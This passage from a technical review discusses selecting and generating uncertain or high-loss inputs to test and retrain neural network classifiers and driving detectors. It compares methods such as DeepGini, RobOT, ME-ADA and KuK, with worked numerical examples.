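The same study included a task closer to driving, in which two networks used camera images from a flight simulator to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line. On the weaker network, 400 random images raised the share of acceptable estimates from 90.53% to 99.05%. Choosing the 400 images by dropout uncertainty raised it to 99.71% with 10 passes and 99.56% with 100. On the stronger network, random choice did about as well, reaching 99.86%, compared with 99.89% for dropout uncertainty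 with 10 passes and 99.84% with 100.

Ma and colleagues ran the full loop on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They tested eight combinations of network and dataset, with three repetitions of each run. They compared uncertainty scores with surprise scores, random choice, and neuron coverage, a family of measures based on which units an input activates. Choosing inputs by uncertainty or surprise improved accuracy fastest, while neuron coverage did about as well as random choice.

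The accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 networks rose by 10.4 percentage points as the training set grew from the first 10,000 images to the full 50,000. After three batches, with half of the images, accuracy had risen by 8.4 points when images were selected by dropout variance and by 6.9 points when they were selected by one of the neuron coverage scores.

The best uncertainty scores improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random choice. The paper's examples compare accuracy gains at equal numbers of images, so this doesn't mean that a developer needs half as many labels. The advantage disappears as the pool of images runs out, because every method ends up with the same training set.

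Different uncertainty scores worked best for finding errors and for retraining. The highest softmax probability, where a low value means uncertainty, was among the best scores for finding misclassified images. The best scores for retraining measured disagreement between 50 dropout passes and used the softmax probability to break ties, but they were only slightly better than the other uncertainty scores. This result is consistent with the argument for mutual information, which also measures disagreement between passes.

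Only accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) improved. Robustness against the fast gradient sign method hardly changed in any round, and the largest difference across all networks and scores was 0.022. Developers therefore shouldn't expect training on uncertain natural images to make a network resistant to attacks.

Weiss and Tonella (2022) concluded in a replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, that simple techniques work well for both finding errors and active learning. A newer comparison, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports their conclusion about finding errors but does not cover retraining. It compared the paper's own method with 22 others on six image and text datasets, each in an unaltered, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Entropy had an average rank of 5.8, as good as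 any existing method. Given the model's probabilities, it ranked each dataset in less than 0.1 seconds, while several specialised methods took more than ten minutes.

### Uncertain inputs and high-loss inputs

Uncertainty can be a poor criterion for choosing from a pool of adversarial images, because many attacks cause the model to make errors with high confidence. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed selecting such images by their loss instead.

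Suppose a classifier gives one altered image of a cyclist 0.50 for "cyclist" and 0.50 for "pedestrian", and gives another 0.01 and 0.99. The DeepGini score is 0.50 for the first image and 0.02 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, is 0.69 for the first and 4.61 for the second, so ranking by loss reverses the order. Training on the second image also corrects the model more strongly, because the prediction is further from the label. Wang and colleagues plotted the loss of the images each method selected and found that the images selected by DeepGini often had low loss.

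Ranking by loss alone has a drawback, because some original images are easy to turn into high-loss versions and would dominate the batch. The researchers therefore measure how close an altered image is to the highest loss within its own perturbation budget. If no value may change by more than ε, their score is

c(xₜ) = ε · Σ |gᵢ| − Σ (xₜᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · gᵢ

Here x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the altered one, and g is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, with one entry per pixel value i. The first sum is the largest rise in loss that the budget allows if the gradient stays the same. The second sum is the part of that rise that the alteration already produces.

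For example, if two pixel values have gradient entries 2 and −1 and the budget is 0.1, the first sum is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An alteration that raised the first value by 0.1 and lowered the second by 0.1 uses all 0.3, so the score is 0. An alteration that raised both by 0.1 uses only 0.1, so the score is 0.2. A low score therefore means that the loss can't increase much further.

When the budget limits the overall size of the change instead of each value, the score simplifies to ε times the length of the gradient. This version is less reliable because the gradient is also close to 0 when the model classifies an image correctly with near certainty.

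Wang and colleagues selected images with higher scores as well as those with the lowest. One of their strategies takes half the batch from each end of the ranking. The other divides the range of scores into equal sections and randomly draws the same number of images from each.

They tested both on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One pool of images came from two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller gradient steps. Three more pools came from programs that alter images to increase neuron coverage. From each pool, they selected between 1% and 10% of the images, retrained the network for 10 more passes through the data (40 for CIFAR-10), and measured accuracy on 20,000 images altered by the two attacks.

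The loss-guided strategies beat DeepGini in all but one case, and the paper reports that they improved robustness by 50.65% more on average. This percentage is relative, so if DeepGini raised accuracy on attacked images by 20 points, a 50% larger improvement would be 30 points. The averages for the four pools are 30.48%, 84.62%, 54.91% and 35.92%, and their mean is 51.48%, slightly different from the reported average. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other datasets.

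The advantage also held on images altered by a method not used in the retraining. Networks retrained on images from the two attacks correctly classified an average of 50.0% of the images from DeepXplore, one of the coverage programs, when the retraining batch came from both ends of the ranking, and 37.0% when it was selected with DeepGini. On CIFAR-10 the figures were only 25.3% and 12.9%, so neither method made that network robust.

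The second strategy, which selects images from across the whole range of scores, also beat DeepGini in most cases, so some of the improvement could come from a more varied batch rather than from loss. The experiment did not include a comparison with random selection, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

The loss-guided score also needs the correct label, so a developer can't use it to decide which recorded frames people should label. Uncertainty remains the practical option for that task, and *RobOT* doesn't provide evidence against using it there.

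Evidence conflicts on how well uncertainty scores find errors in pools that include adversarially attacked images. Ma and colleagues ranked images by highest softmax probability and measured the ranking's correlation with the network's actual errors, where 0 means no relationship. Adding attacked images to the natural ones raised the correlation from 0.10–0.36 to 0.64–0.78. Li and colleagues mixed equal numbers of natural and attacked images and found almost no relationship on three of four image datasets. On their scale, where a random order gets about 50, the uncertainty score DeepGini got 51.6 on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6 on CIFAR-10 and 50.3 on SVHN. It did well only on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, where it got 84.3.

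A likely explanation is that attacks stop at different points. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that stop as soon as the model makes an error, which leaves the image near the boundary between two classes, where the model is uncertain. An attack that continues past the boundary can produce a confident error. Before ranking a pool of altered images by uncertainty, a developer should therefore label a small random sample and check how many of the errors are confident.

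### Duplicates, outliers and ambiguous objects

The loop scores each input separately, so it can fill a batch with near-copies. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds behind a half-hidden cyclist, recording at two frames per second gives 60 almost identical images with almost the same high score. The model can learn most of what they contain from the first one labeled. Smaller batches reduce the problem, because the model's uncertainty about the remaining frames should fall after retraining. Pools of altered images can also contain near-copies. Wang and colleagues noticed that one coverage program tended to make many versions of the same original image.

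The simplest way to avoid redundant frames from recordings is to set a limit, such as one frame per drive every ten seconds. A more general method is to shortlist the 1,000 most uncertain frames, cluster their feature vectors into 100 groups, and label the most uncertain frame in each group. Li and colleagues describe an existing method, DATIS, that also ranks inputs and then removes redundant ones. On one text dataset, DATIS found more errors than their own method at the same labelling budget.

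In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) show that variety has a drawback, using attacked images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They count types of error, where a type is a pair of true and predicted classes, such as a 7 that the network classifies as a 1. With ten classes, there are 90 possible types. They also measure the share of possible errors that each selected batch contains.

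In one comparison on MNIST, feature density found more varied errors than DeepGini, with a variety score of 0.95 against 0.44. But its batch contained only 18% of the possible errors, compared with 94% for DeepGini and 87% for random choice. Inputs unlike the training data are varied, but the model still classifies many of them correctly. In eight of the 24 comparisons, random choice found at least as many errors as DeepGini. These figures are only a rough guide, because some reported values exceed the measures' maximum of 1.

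Rahman and Eisty also propose their own method, which trains a substitute model to imitate the tested one, makes slightly altered copies of the substitute, and ranks inputs by how many copies change their prediction. The method doesn't need the tested model's probabilities, which is useful if a supplier provides only the predicted class. However, its variety score was lower than DeepGini's in most comparisons.

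Outliers can also fill a batch with examples of one fault, because a raindrop on the lens or a failed LiDAR beam can raise the uncertainty of every frame in a drive. Feature density makes this more likely because it responds strongly to corrupted scenes. Some of these frames can be useful, since cars do drive with wet lenses, but labeling an object that the fault has removed from the image will teach the model to guess.

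Li and colleagues combine an ambiguity term with a typicality term, which measures how much an input resembles the training data. Both terms use feature density, which the researchers estimate separately for each class from the input's distance to its nearest neighbours. On a balanced dataset of 50,000 images in ten classes, their default setting uses the distance to about the seventh nearest neighbour.

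The ambiguity term compares the predicted class with its strongest competitor and is high when both are about equally likely. The atypicality term is high when there are few examples of the predicted class nearby. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, the researchers combine them as

score = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

where λ is usually 0.2. Three invented objects show the effect.

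| Object | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyclist | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Cyclist that resembles a pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Unfamiliar vehicle, classified as a cyclist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Without the atypicality term, the unfamiliar vehicle would rank the same as the ordinary cyclist. The combined score found errors earlier than all other methods in 14 of 18 settings and came second in the other four. Its lead over DeepGini was 0.5 to 3.8 points on unaltered images, but much larger on two of the adversarial pools where DeepGini had failed. Among the pools where DeepGini had failed, the combined score reached 66.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 65.8 on SVHN, but only 55.6 on CIFAR-10.

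The atypicality term ranks outliers higher, which is correct for finding errors but can be wrong for choosing training data. A frame from a broken camera would get the highest possible atypicality. Giving the term a negative weight would rank such frames lower, but it would also lower frames with rare objects, such as a motorised tricycle absent from a European model's training data, because faulty frames and rare objects are both far from the training data. It is safer to use sensor diagnostics or a quick human check to remove faulty frames before ranking, and to keep unusual but intact ones.

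Ambiguous objects need another remedy because they can look typical. In the aircraft experiment, Byun and colleagues found that the top-ranked inputs included runway images taken near an intersection, where no centre line was visible. Such images can be labelled with the true position, but they don't contain the information needed to estimate it. Mutual information should rank them lower than entropy does. A developer can also let labellers mark an object as undecidable, then exclude it from retraining.

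Selecting inputs by uncertainty or typicality doesn't reliably find confident errors on ordinary-looking objects, so it makes sense to fill part of each batch, perhaps a fifth, with random inputs. Their labels also give an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate, which the uncertain inputs can't provide.

### Selecting frames for a driving detector

The experiments above mostly used small images of single objects, so the gains don't transfer directly to driving detectors. The classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about equally common, which makes random selection a strong baseline. Road data is far less balanced. If one frame in 10,000 shows a motorised tricycle, a random batch of 5,000 separate frames has a 39% chance of containing at least one. Selection by uncertainty could therefore help more on the road than on digits, but only if the detector produces a detection for the tricycle.

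Labelling effort also differs, since a CIFAR-10 image needs one label while a driving frame may need anywhere from two boxes to fifty. Suppose a detector reaches the desired mAP after training on either 3,000 random frames with 15 objects each or 2,000 selected frames with 30 objects each. Selection reduces the number of frames by a third but increases the number of boxes from 45,000 to 60,000. Ranking frames by the sum of their object scores makes this outcome likely. Labelling savings should therefore be measured in boxes or working hours.

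A random baseline is also weak when the frames come from a few long drives, because many of them will be near-copies. Almost any rule that spreads the selection over time will beat it. A fairer baseline draws frames evenly across drives. If selecting by uncertainty beats only the random baseline, the benefit may come from avoiding duplicates.

Rescoring can take a lot of computing time. At an assumed 0.1 seconds per LiDAR sweep, one pass over the 390,000 sweeps in nuScenes takes about 11 hours, and six dropout passes take about 65 hours. A developer can reduce this by scoring the whole archive with a single pass and running repeated passes only on the highest-ranked few per cent. The first ranking will exclude any frame on which the detector is confidently wrong, so the random part of the batch should come from the full archive.

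## Generating inputs that raise a model's uncertainty

Selection can only find hard inputs that already exist. To get new ones, a developer can start from a labelled recording and search for a small change that makes the model less sure. For an input x with label y, the problem is

maximise U(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, while y stays the correct label of x + δ

Here U is the uncertainty score, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the perturbation budget.

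A program can check the size of a change but not whether the label is still correct. The developer therefore sets a budget for the size, on the assumption that a small change can't turn a cyclist into a pedestrian. How well this works depends partly on how the developer measures size. Suppose a program moves each of a cyclist's 80 LiDAR points by 0.05 metres. The Euclidean norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared movements) is about 0.45 metres. A budget of 0.45 metres on the norm would also let the program move one point by 0.45 metres and leave the other 79 alone, which a limit of 0.05 metres on each point would prevent.

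### A cost function for LiDAR objects

Unal and colleagues turned the problem into a cost that a search program minimises for each cropped LiDAR object:

noise* = arg min ( α/U + ‖noise‖ + β · 1(prediction correct) ), with ‖noise‖ < ε

The first term falls as uncertainty rises, and the second keeps the change small. The third adds β if the model still classifies the altered object correctly and nothing otherwise, so the search favours changes that cause errors. The weights α and β set the importance of uncertainty and errors relative to the size of the change.

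U has to refer to the altered object, because the stated aim is to raise the model's uncertainty. The paper prints U for the unaltered object, but that would make the first term a constant, and the search would only look for the smallest change that causes an error.

Three invented candidates show how the cost works with α = β = 0.6, the best of the 16 combinations Unal and colleagues tried.

| Candidate | U | Noise | α/U | Error term | Cost |
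|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Unsure error | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Confident error | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The search picks the unsure error and ranks the confident error last, behind an object the model still classifies correctly. If the unaltered object also had an uncertainty of 0.2, its score would be 3.6, so turning it into a confident error would barely improve the score. For a self-driving car, however, the confident error is probably the most dangerous of the three, because the model's output gives no sign of it.

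Dividing by U also makes the search give the most weight to inputs on which the model is very sure. Raising U from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost by 3.0, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers it by only 0.05. Once the model is moderately uncertain about an object, raising U further lowers the cost only slightly, and the noise term starts to matter more.

The right weights depend on the scale of U, so a developer who switches to another score needs to choose new ones. The example uses values that would suit entropy, but Unal and colleagues name the variance over Monte Carlo dropout passes as their score. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so on that scale α/U would never fall below 2.4 and would usually outweigh the other two terms.

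The size of the budget is unclear too. Unal and colleagues set it to 30% of the training dataset, which is not a distance, and later use the same percentage for the share of altered objects they add to the training data. Without a limit in metres, readers cannot easily judge whether the altered objects still look like cyclists or trucks.

### The genetic search

To minimise the cost, Unal and colleagues used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several conflicting objectives. It works as follows:

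1. Create a population of random changes to the object.
2. Run the model on every altered object and compute the objectives.
3. Sort the candidates into fronts. A candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second contains those that only the first front dominates, and so on.
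4. Fill the next generation front by front. If a front has more candidates than there are places left, keep those with the largest crowding distance, meaning those whose neighbours on the front are furthest away.
5. Combine pairs of survivors, make small random changes to the results, and return to step 2.

The paper's pseudocode keeps the candidates with the smallest crowding distance, which would make the population less varied. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the researchers ran the algorithm from pymoo, a standard Python library.

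The sorting in step 3 is useful when objectives conflict. If uncertainty, noise and correctness were separate objectives, the unsure error in the table would dominate the confident error, which has the same noise and less uncertainty. But if the confident error had a noise of only 0.3, nothing would dominate it, because the unsure error would have more noise and the first candidate isn't an error. NSGA-II would keep the confident error as one of several trade-offs, and the developer could decide whether to use it.

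The printed formula, however, adds the three terms into a single cost. The candidate with the lower cost then always dominates, so each front contains one candidate unless there are ties, and the sorting only ranks candidates by cost. There are no trade-offs for crowding distance to spread candidates across, and a simpler genetic algorithm would work as well. The tuning of α and β also suggests that the researchers used the sum, because scaling separate objectives wouldn't change which candidates dominate.

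A genetic search needs only the model's outputs, so a developer can use it on a supplier's perception model, as long as the model returns an uncertainty score. But it takes a lot of computing time. With 100 candidates, 50 generations and 50 dropout passes, a search runs the network 250,000 times for a single object. Unal and colleagues acknowledge that NSGA-II is slow. They say maximising uncertainty through a loss function performs similarly and runs faster, but they give no figures and leave it to future work.

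### Following the gradient

If the developer has access to the model's parameters, the program can calculate which change to the input raises uncertainty fastest, just as the fast gradient sign method does for the loss. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, point out that this also works for dropout scores, because the variance over dropout passes is differentiable with respect to the input. They used this gradient to attack image classifiers and found it about as effective as the loss gradient. Combining the two gradients raised the share of successful attacks from 82.59% to 85.40% on MNIST, from 82.86% to 89.92% on Fashion-MNIST and from 88.06% to 90.03% on CIFAR-10. These figures measure how often an attack causes an error, and an attack that causes more errors doesn't necessarily produce better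 training data.

The same gradient can also be used on a whole dataset at once. A survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), describes PD-UA, a method that uses Monte Carlo dropout to find one change that misleads a network on many images.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, used an uncertainty gradient to make training data. Their method, ME-ADA, starts from a labelled image x₀ and searches for

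x* = arg max { L(x, y) + β · h(x) − γ · ‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖² }

L is the loss, h is the entropy of the model's class probabilities, and z is the network's feature vector. β now weights the entropy term. The last term, weighted by γ, keeps the altered image close to the original in the network's feature space instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Both loss and uncertainty therefore guide the search. Without the entropy term, the search becomes an earlier method called adversarial data augmentation (ADA), so ADA is a natural control for the experiments.

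Generation and training alternate. In the digit experiment, the network trained for 100 steps, and then the program altered each image with 15 gradient steps and added the results to the training set. After three such rounds, training continued on the enlarged set. The program therefore generated images using three successive versions of the network, whereas a single round would have used only the first.

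Zhao and colleagues justify the entropy term with the information bottleneck, a theory that a good network keeps the information it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. They reason that an image is hard if the network can't compress it in this way. This means searching for images with a high I(X; Z), the mutual information between the input X and its features Z. Computing that directly is practically impossible for images, but the predicted class Ŷ depends on the input only through the features, so

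I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X) = H(Ŷ)

The last step holds because a network with fixed parameters always gives the same class for the same input, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero. Raising the entropy of the predictions therefore raises a lower bound on I(X; Z).

The derivation is weakest where it replaces H(Ŷ) with h, the quantity that the program calculates. H(Ŷ) describes how varied the predicted classes are across the whole dataset, while h measures how unsure the network is about one image. If a network classifies half the images as "cyclist" and half as "pedestrian", each with probability 1, H(Ŷ) is 0.693 nats but the average of h is 0. The average of h is still a lower bound on H(Ŷ), but it can be very loose. The derivation is best read as motivation for the entropy term, and the case for using that term depends on the experiments.

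The first experiment trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections of digits. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.95% | 55.96% | 43.85% | 79.92% | 52.9% |
| Loss only (ADA) | 35.70% | 58.65% | 47.18% | 80.40% | 55.5% |
| Loss and entropy (ME-ADA) | 42.00% | 63.98% | 49.80% | 79.10% | 58.7% |
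| ME-ADA with a Bayesian network | 42.56% | 63.27% | 50.39% | 81.04% | 59.3% |

The loss-guided search improved the mean by 2.6 points over standard training, and the entropy term added another 3.2. It helped most on SVHN, whose photographed house numbers look least like MNIST, and slightly lowered accuracy on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST.

The Bayesian version draws several sets of weights and maximises the average entropy of their predictions. Zhao and colleagues attribute its small advantage to a better estimate of uncertainty. But mutual information subtracts this average entropy, so the Bayesian search doesn't specifically target disagreement between the sampled models, and factors other than model uncertainty can raise its score. An experiment that maximised mutual information instead would better test whether this distinction matters for generating inputs.

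The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of objects. The researchers trained a network on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 69.9% with ADA and 72.2% with ME-ADA. The improvement was 3.5 points on photographs but only 0.1 on cartoons.

The third experiment is closer to sensor problems on the road. Four networks were trained on clean images and tested on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 71.0% with standard training, 75.1% with ADA and 80.5% with ME-ADA. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 44.4%, 48.6% and 52.3%.

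The improvements varied greatly by type of corruption. For one of the networks on CIFAR-10, ME-ADA raised accuracy by about 25% on glass blur and three kinds of pixel noise compared with standard training, but slightly lowered it on fog, brightness and contrast. The altered images mainly made the network more robust to fine-grained disturbances. A car's camera encounters fog and changes in brightness every day, so the average improvement overstates how much this method would help with driving.

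ME-ADA also covers only part of a detector's task. A detector uses regression, the prediction of continuous values, to predict the positions and sizes of its boxes. Zhao and colleagues state that their entropy bound can't be applied directly to regression, so the search would need another score for these outputs, such as the predicted variance of the box coordinates.

### What later work found

Later researchers criticised the limited range of changes this kind of search can find. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) argues that adversarial augmentation often produces only localised changes, and *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) adds that the method can't cover styles far from the training data. For example, a search that adjusts pixels in small steps is unlikely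 to turn a daytime street scene into a rainy night scene.

One response is to reward distance from the original. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) combines the loss with a limit on how far an image may move in feature space and a term that encourages larger shifts. Another response is to search over the settings of image operations instead of pixels. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) applies chains of ordinary operations, such as changes in hue and brightness, and uses the gradient to find settings that raise the loss and the entropy, while keeping the penalty on distance in feature space. It had the best average accuracy of the methods compared on the digit collections, PACS and a larger set of images in different styles. This suggests that the entropy term remains useful, but also that it matters a great deal what the search is allowed to change. For camera images,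 it is also easier to keep a few settings for brightness, fog density or blur realistic than thousands of separate pixel values.

The need for a search is less certain. AugMix mixes randomly chosen image operations and doesn't use the model to find hard inputs. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) measured AugMix's accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR images with two of the network designs that Zhao and colleagues had used.

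| Training method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-ADA (Zhao and colleagues) | 83.3% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 57.3% |
| AugMix (AugMax study) | 89.0% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| AugMax (AugMax study) | 90.7% | 92.1% | 66.4% | 68.9% |

This comparison is not controlled because the two studies used different training settings. In the AugMax study, for example, the WideResNet trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. But standard training gave similar results in both studies (73.1% and 73.7% for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10), so the settings probably don't explain the whole gap.

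AugMax also starts from random operations but uses the loss to find the hardest mixture of them. It beat AugMix by 1.7 to 3.5 points in the table, partly because of a change in the network's normalisation layers. Choosing harder mixtures therefore improved the results further, but by less than random variety had on its own. A test of whether uncertainty guidance improves robustness therefore needs to compare it with random alterations of similar strength as well as with the original model.

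### Uncertainty-guided and loss-guided search

A two-class linear classifier shows why the two kinds of search can produce different inputs. It computes the logit x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ from three input values and converts it into a probability for the correct class, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The decision boundary is at logit 0, where both classes have a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the input is (2, 0.5, 1), so the logit is 2. The logit falls fastest if the first and third values decrease and the second increases. If each value changes by s, the logit falls by s · (1 + 2 + 1) = 4s.

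| Step per value | Input | Logit | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.365 nats |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 nats |
| 1 | (1, 1.5, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.365 nats |

When each input value can change by at most 1, a loss-guided search makes the full change and produces a wrong answer. The entropy of this answer is 0.365 nats, the same as for the original, so the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the correct one. An uncertainty-guided search stops halfway, because entropy is highest at the decision boundary and falls beyond it. This search therefore generates inputs near the boundary.

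The loss-guided and uncertainty-guided searches start in the same direction if the model classifies the original object correctly, and in opposite directions if it doesn't. From a logit of −2, for example, the loss-guided search makes the error worse, while the uncertainty-guided search moves the logit back towards 0 and makes the error milder. The third term in Unal and colleagues' cost function reduces this problem by adding β when the model's classification becomes correct again.

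The result of a combined search depends on the weights. Zhao and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 10 in the digit experiment. With that weight, and ignoring the penalty on distance, a gradient search on the linear classifier would stop at a logit of about −0.23, just past the boundary. With a weight of 1, the loss would outweigh the entropy, and the search would use its entire budget. Two methods described as "loss plus entropy" could therefore generate very different training data.

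Loss-guided search doesn't always end in confident errors. If the budget is too small to move an input far past the boundary, the search stops near the boundary. In the AugMax study, Wang and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent and found that they had collapsed into a small region around the borders between classes. Real networks also have curved boundaries and more than two classes, so the clean separation in the table is an idealisation.

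It is still unclear which search produces better training data. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding entropy to the loss helped models handle corrupted images and unfamiliar styles, but they didn't test entropy alone. In the *RobOT* experiments, models withstood attacks better when their training images were selected by loss rather than by DeepGini, but the images were selected from a set that other programs had already altered.

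### Searching for confident errors

Uncertainty-guided generation has a blind spot for confident errors because its objective counts against them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, asked whether common testing methods leave out whole types of input, and built a tool called KuK (short for "to Know the UnKnown") to generate the missing ones. They described each input with two measures:

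- The prediction confidence score is the highest class probability minus the second highest. It is close to 0 near a decision boundary and close to 1 when the model strongly favours one class.
- The variation ratio for the original prediction is the share of dropout passes whose class differs from the class that the model gives without dropout. If 10 of 50 passes give a different class, the ratio is 0.2.

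The second measure can detect an error that doesn't show up as disagreement between the passes. If the original model is wrong and every dropout pass is right, the passes agree perfectly, but the ratio is 1. This may help explain why the variation ratio separated correctly classified images from attacked ones better than mutual information did. For NIN, a network for CIFAR-10, the variation ratio's AUROC was 98.8% to 99.5%, depending on the attack, compared with 86.5% to 91.5% for mutual information.

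On NIN, correctly classified images had an average confidence score of 0.953 and a variation ratio of 0.054. Images from four existing gradient-based or optimisation-based attacks had average confidence scores below 0.1 and variation ratios above 0.67. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks stopping as soon as the model makes an error. Testing programs that change images at random can move them further past the decision boundary, and on NIN their images had average confidence scores between 0.384 and 0.608.

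This leaves four uncommon types of input, which KuK searches for with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a correctly classified image, creates 100 versions with random noise, and improves them for up to 50 generations by exchanging pixels between good candidates and adding more noise. Each pixel value may change by at most 0.3, which is large and clearly visible if values run from 0 to 1.

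Finding confident errors takes three stages because a candidate has to pass through the uncertain region first. While the model's predictions are correct for all candidates, the search lowers the confidence score until one prediction is wrong. It then raises the confidence score, giving priority to candidates the model gets wrong. Once the score is high enough, it lowers the variation ratio so that the dropout passes agree on the wrong answer. The first stage increases uncertainty, as ordinary uncertainty-guided generation does, and the other two reduce it.

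Zhang and colleagues ran each search from 200 images per network. They counted a confidence score above 0.7 as high and one below 0.3 as low, and a variation ratio above 0.6 as high and one below 0.4 as low.

| Type of input found | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | NIN (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | MobileNet (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, passes agree: correct / wrong | 124 / 18 | 176 / 22 | 168 / 32 | 83 / 5 |
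| High confidence, passes disagree: correct / wrong | 130 / 46 | 10 / 184 | 11 / 181 | 70 / 11 |
| Low confidence, passes disagree: correct | 172 | 58 | 67 | 152 |
| High confidence, passes agree: wrong | 1 | 165 | 93 | 74 |

The last row contains the confident errors. The search produced such an error from 165 of the 200 images for NIN but from only one image for LeNet-5, so how often it produces them depends heavily on the network and the task. An error counts as confident even if up to 40% of the dropout passes disagree with the model. On NIN, about a quarter of the passes disagreed on average.

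The second row shows that the choice of score also matters. For NIN, the search found 184 errors where the ordinary output was confident but most dropout passes gave another class. A developer using softmax entropy would miss these errors, but the variation ratio would rank them among the most uncertain inputs. A developer who can run repeated passes therefore faces fewer confident errors, though still many.

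The uncommon inputs also got past several defences. On NIN, one defence, which checks whether slightly altered copies of a network change their prediction, correctly identified 97.5% of common inputs as normal or adversarial, but only 5.5% of uncommon ones. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work whether retraining on these inputs makes a network more robust.

Evidence from a driving detector suggests that some confident errors are difficult to produce. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence that runs several versions of a detector and focuses on objects on which their scores disagree. The researchers attacked it with a printed-style patch that hides an object from the detector, and added a penalty for disagreement to favour patches that make all versions miss the object. The penalty didn't make the attack stronger. According to the paper, hiding the object conflicts with keeping the versions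 in agreement, which makes the search harder. But one failed search doesn't show that such errors are rare in ordinary traffic, where they can occur without anyone searching for them.

A simple way to cover the blind spot is to run two searches on the same objects, one guided by uncertainty and one by loss. The loss-guided search can continue past the boundary, and it needs only labels the developer already has. Alternatively, the developer can change the cost function so that the uncertainty term applies only while the prediction is correct. In the example with α = β = 0.6, both errors would then have a cost of 0.4, so the search would not favor the one with higher uncertainty.

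### When maximum uncertainty means an unclear label

Entropy doesn't distinguish model uncertainty from data uncertainty. A search that maximises entropy might move a cyclist's points until the classifier gives "cyclist" and "pedestrian" 0.5 each. The result may still be an obvious cyclist that the model should recognise, or it may be a shape that no human could classify, in which case 0.5 each is the right answer.

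The second outcome becomes more likely as the model improves. The search moves toward the model's boundary between two classes, and the closer that boundary is to the true one, the more often the search will end at objects that are truly ambiguous. A perfect classifier would be uncertain only about such objects, so every successful search for maximum entropy would produce an input with an unclear label.

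Training on these inputs can make the classifier overconfident, because each altered scan keeps the original's label. For example, the classifier may learn to give "cyclist" a probability close to 1 for a scan that is equally likely to show a pedestrian. With many classes, the highest possible entropy is an even worse target. A nine-class model reaches the maximum of 2.20 nats only when it assigns the same probability to every class, including animal, bus and pedestrian, which is a sensible output for a scan that no longer resembles anything.

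These methods only indirectly ensure that the label still fits the altered image. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives any change of label an infinite penalty, but their program copies the original label, so this rule never detects an object that has turned into something else. The penalty on distance in feature space constrains the search more. Zheng and colleagues include it to keep the search from destroying all the information in the original image. However, the features come from the same network whose uncertainty the search is raising, and if that network ignores a cyclist's wheels, removing them will barely change the distance.

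Mutual information is a safer target than entropy because it rises only when the dropout passes give different predictions. The variance over passes, which Unal and colleagues use, has the same advantage. Either target can still produce meaningless inputs that look nothing like the training data, since the passes may differ on those too.

Another safeguard is to keep the correct class as the model's top prediction. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) mentions an image generator that maximises entropy while minimising the loss, which produces images that the model is unsure of but still tends to classify correctly. A developer can get a similar effect by stopping the search when the probability of the correct class falls to, say, 0.55. This lowers the risk of an unclear label but excludes the errors the model could learn most from.

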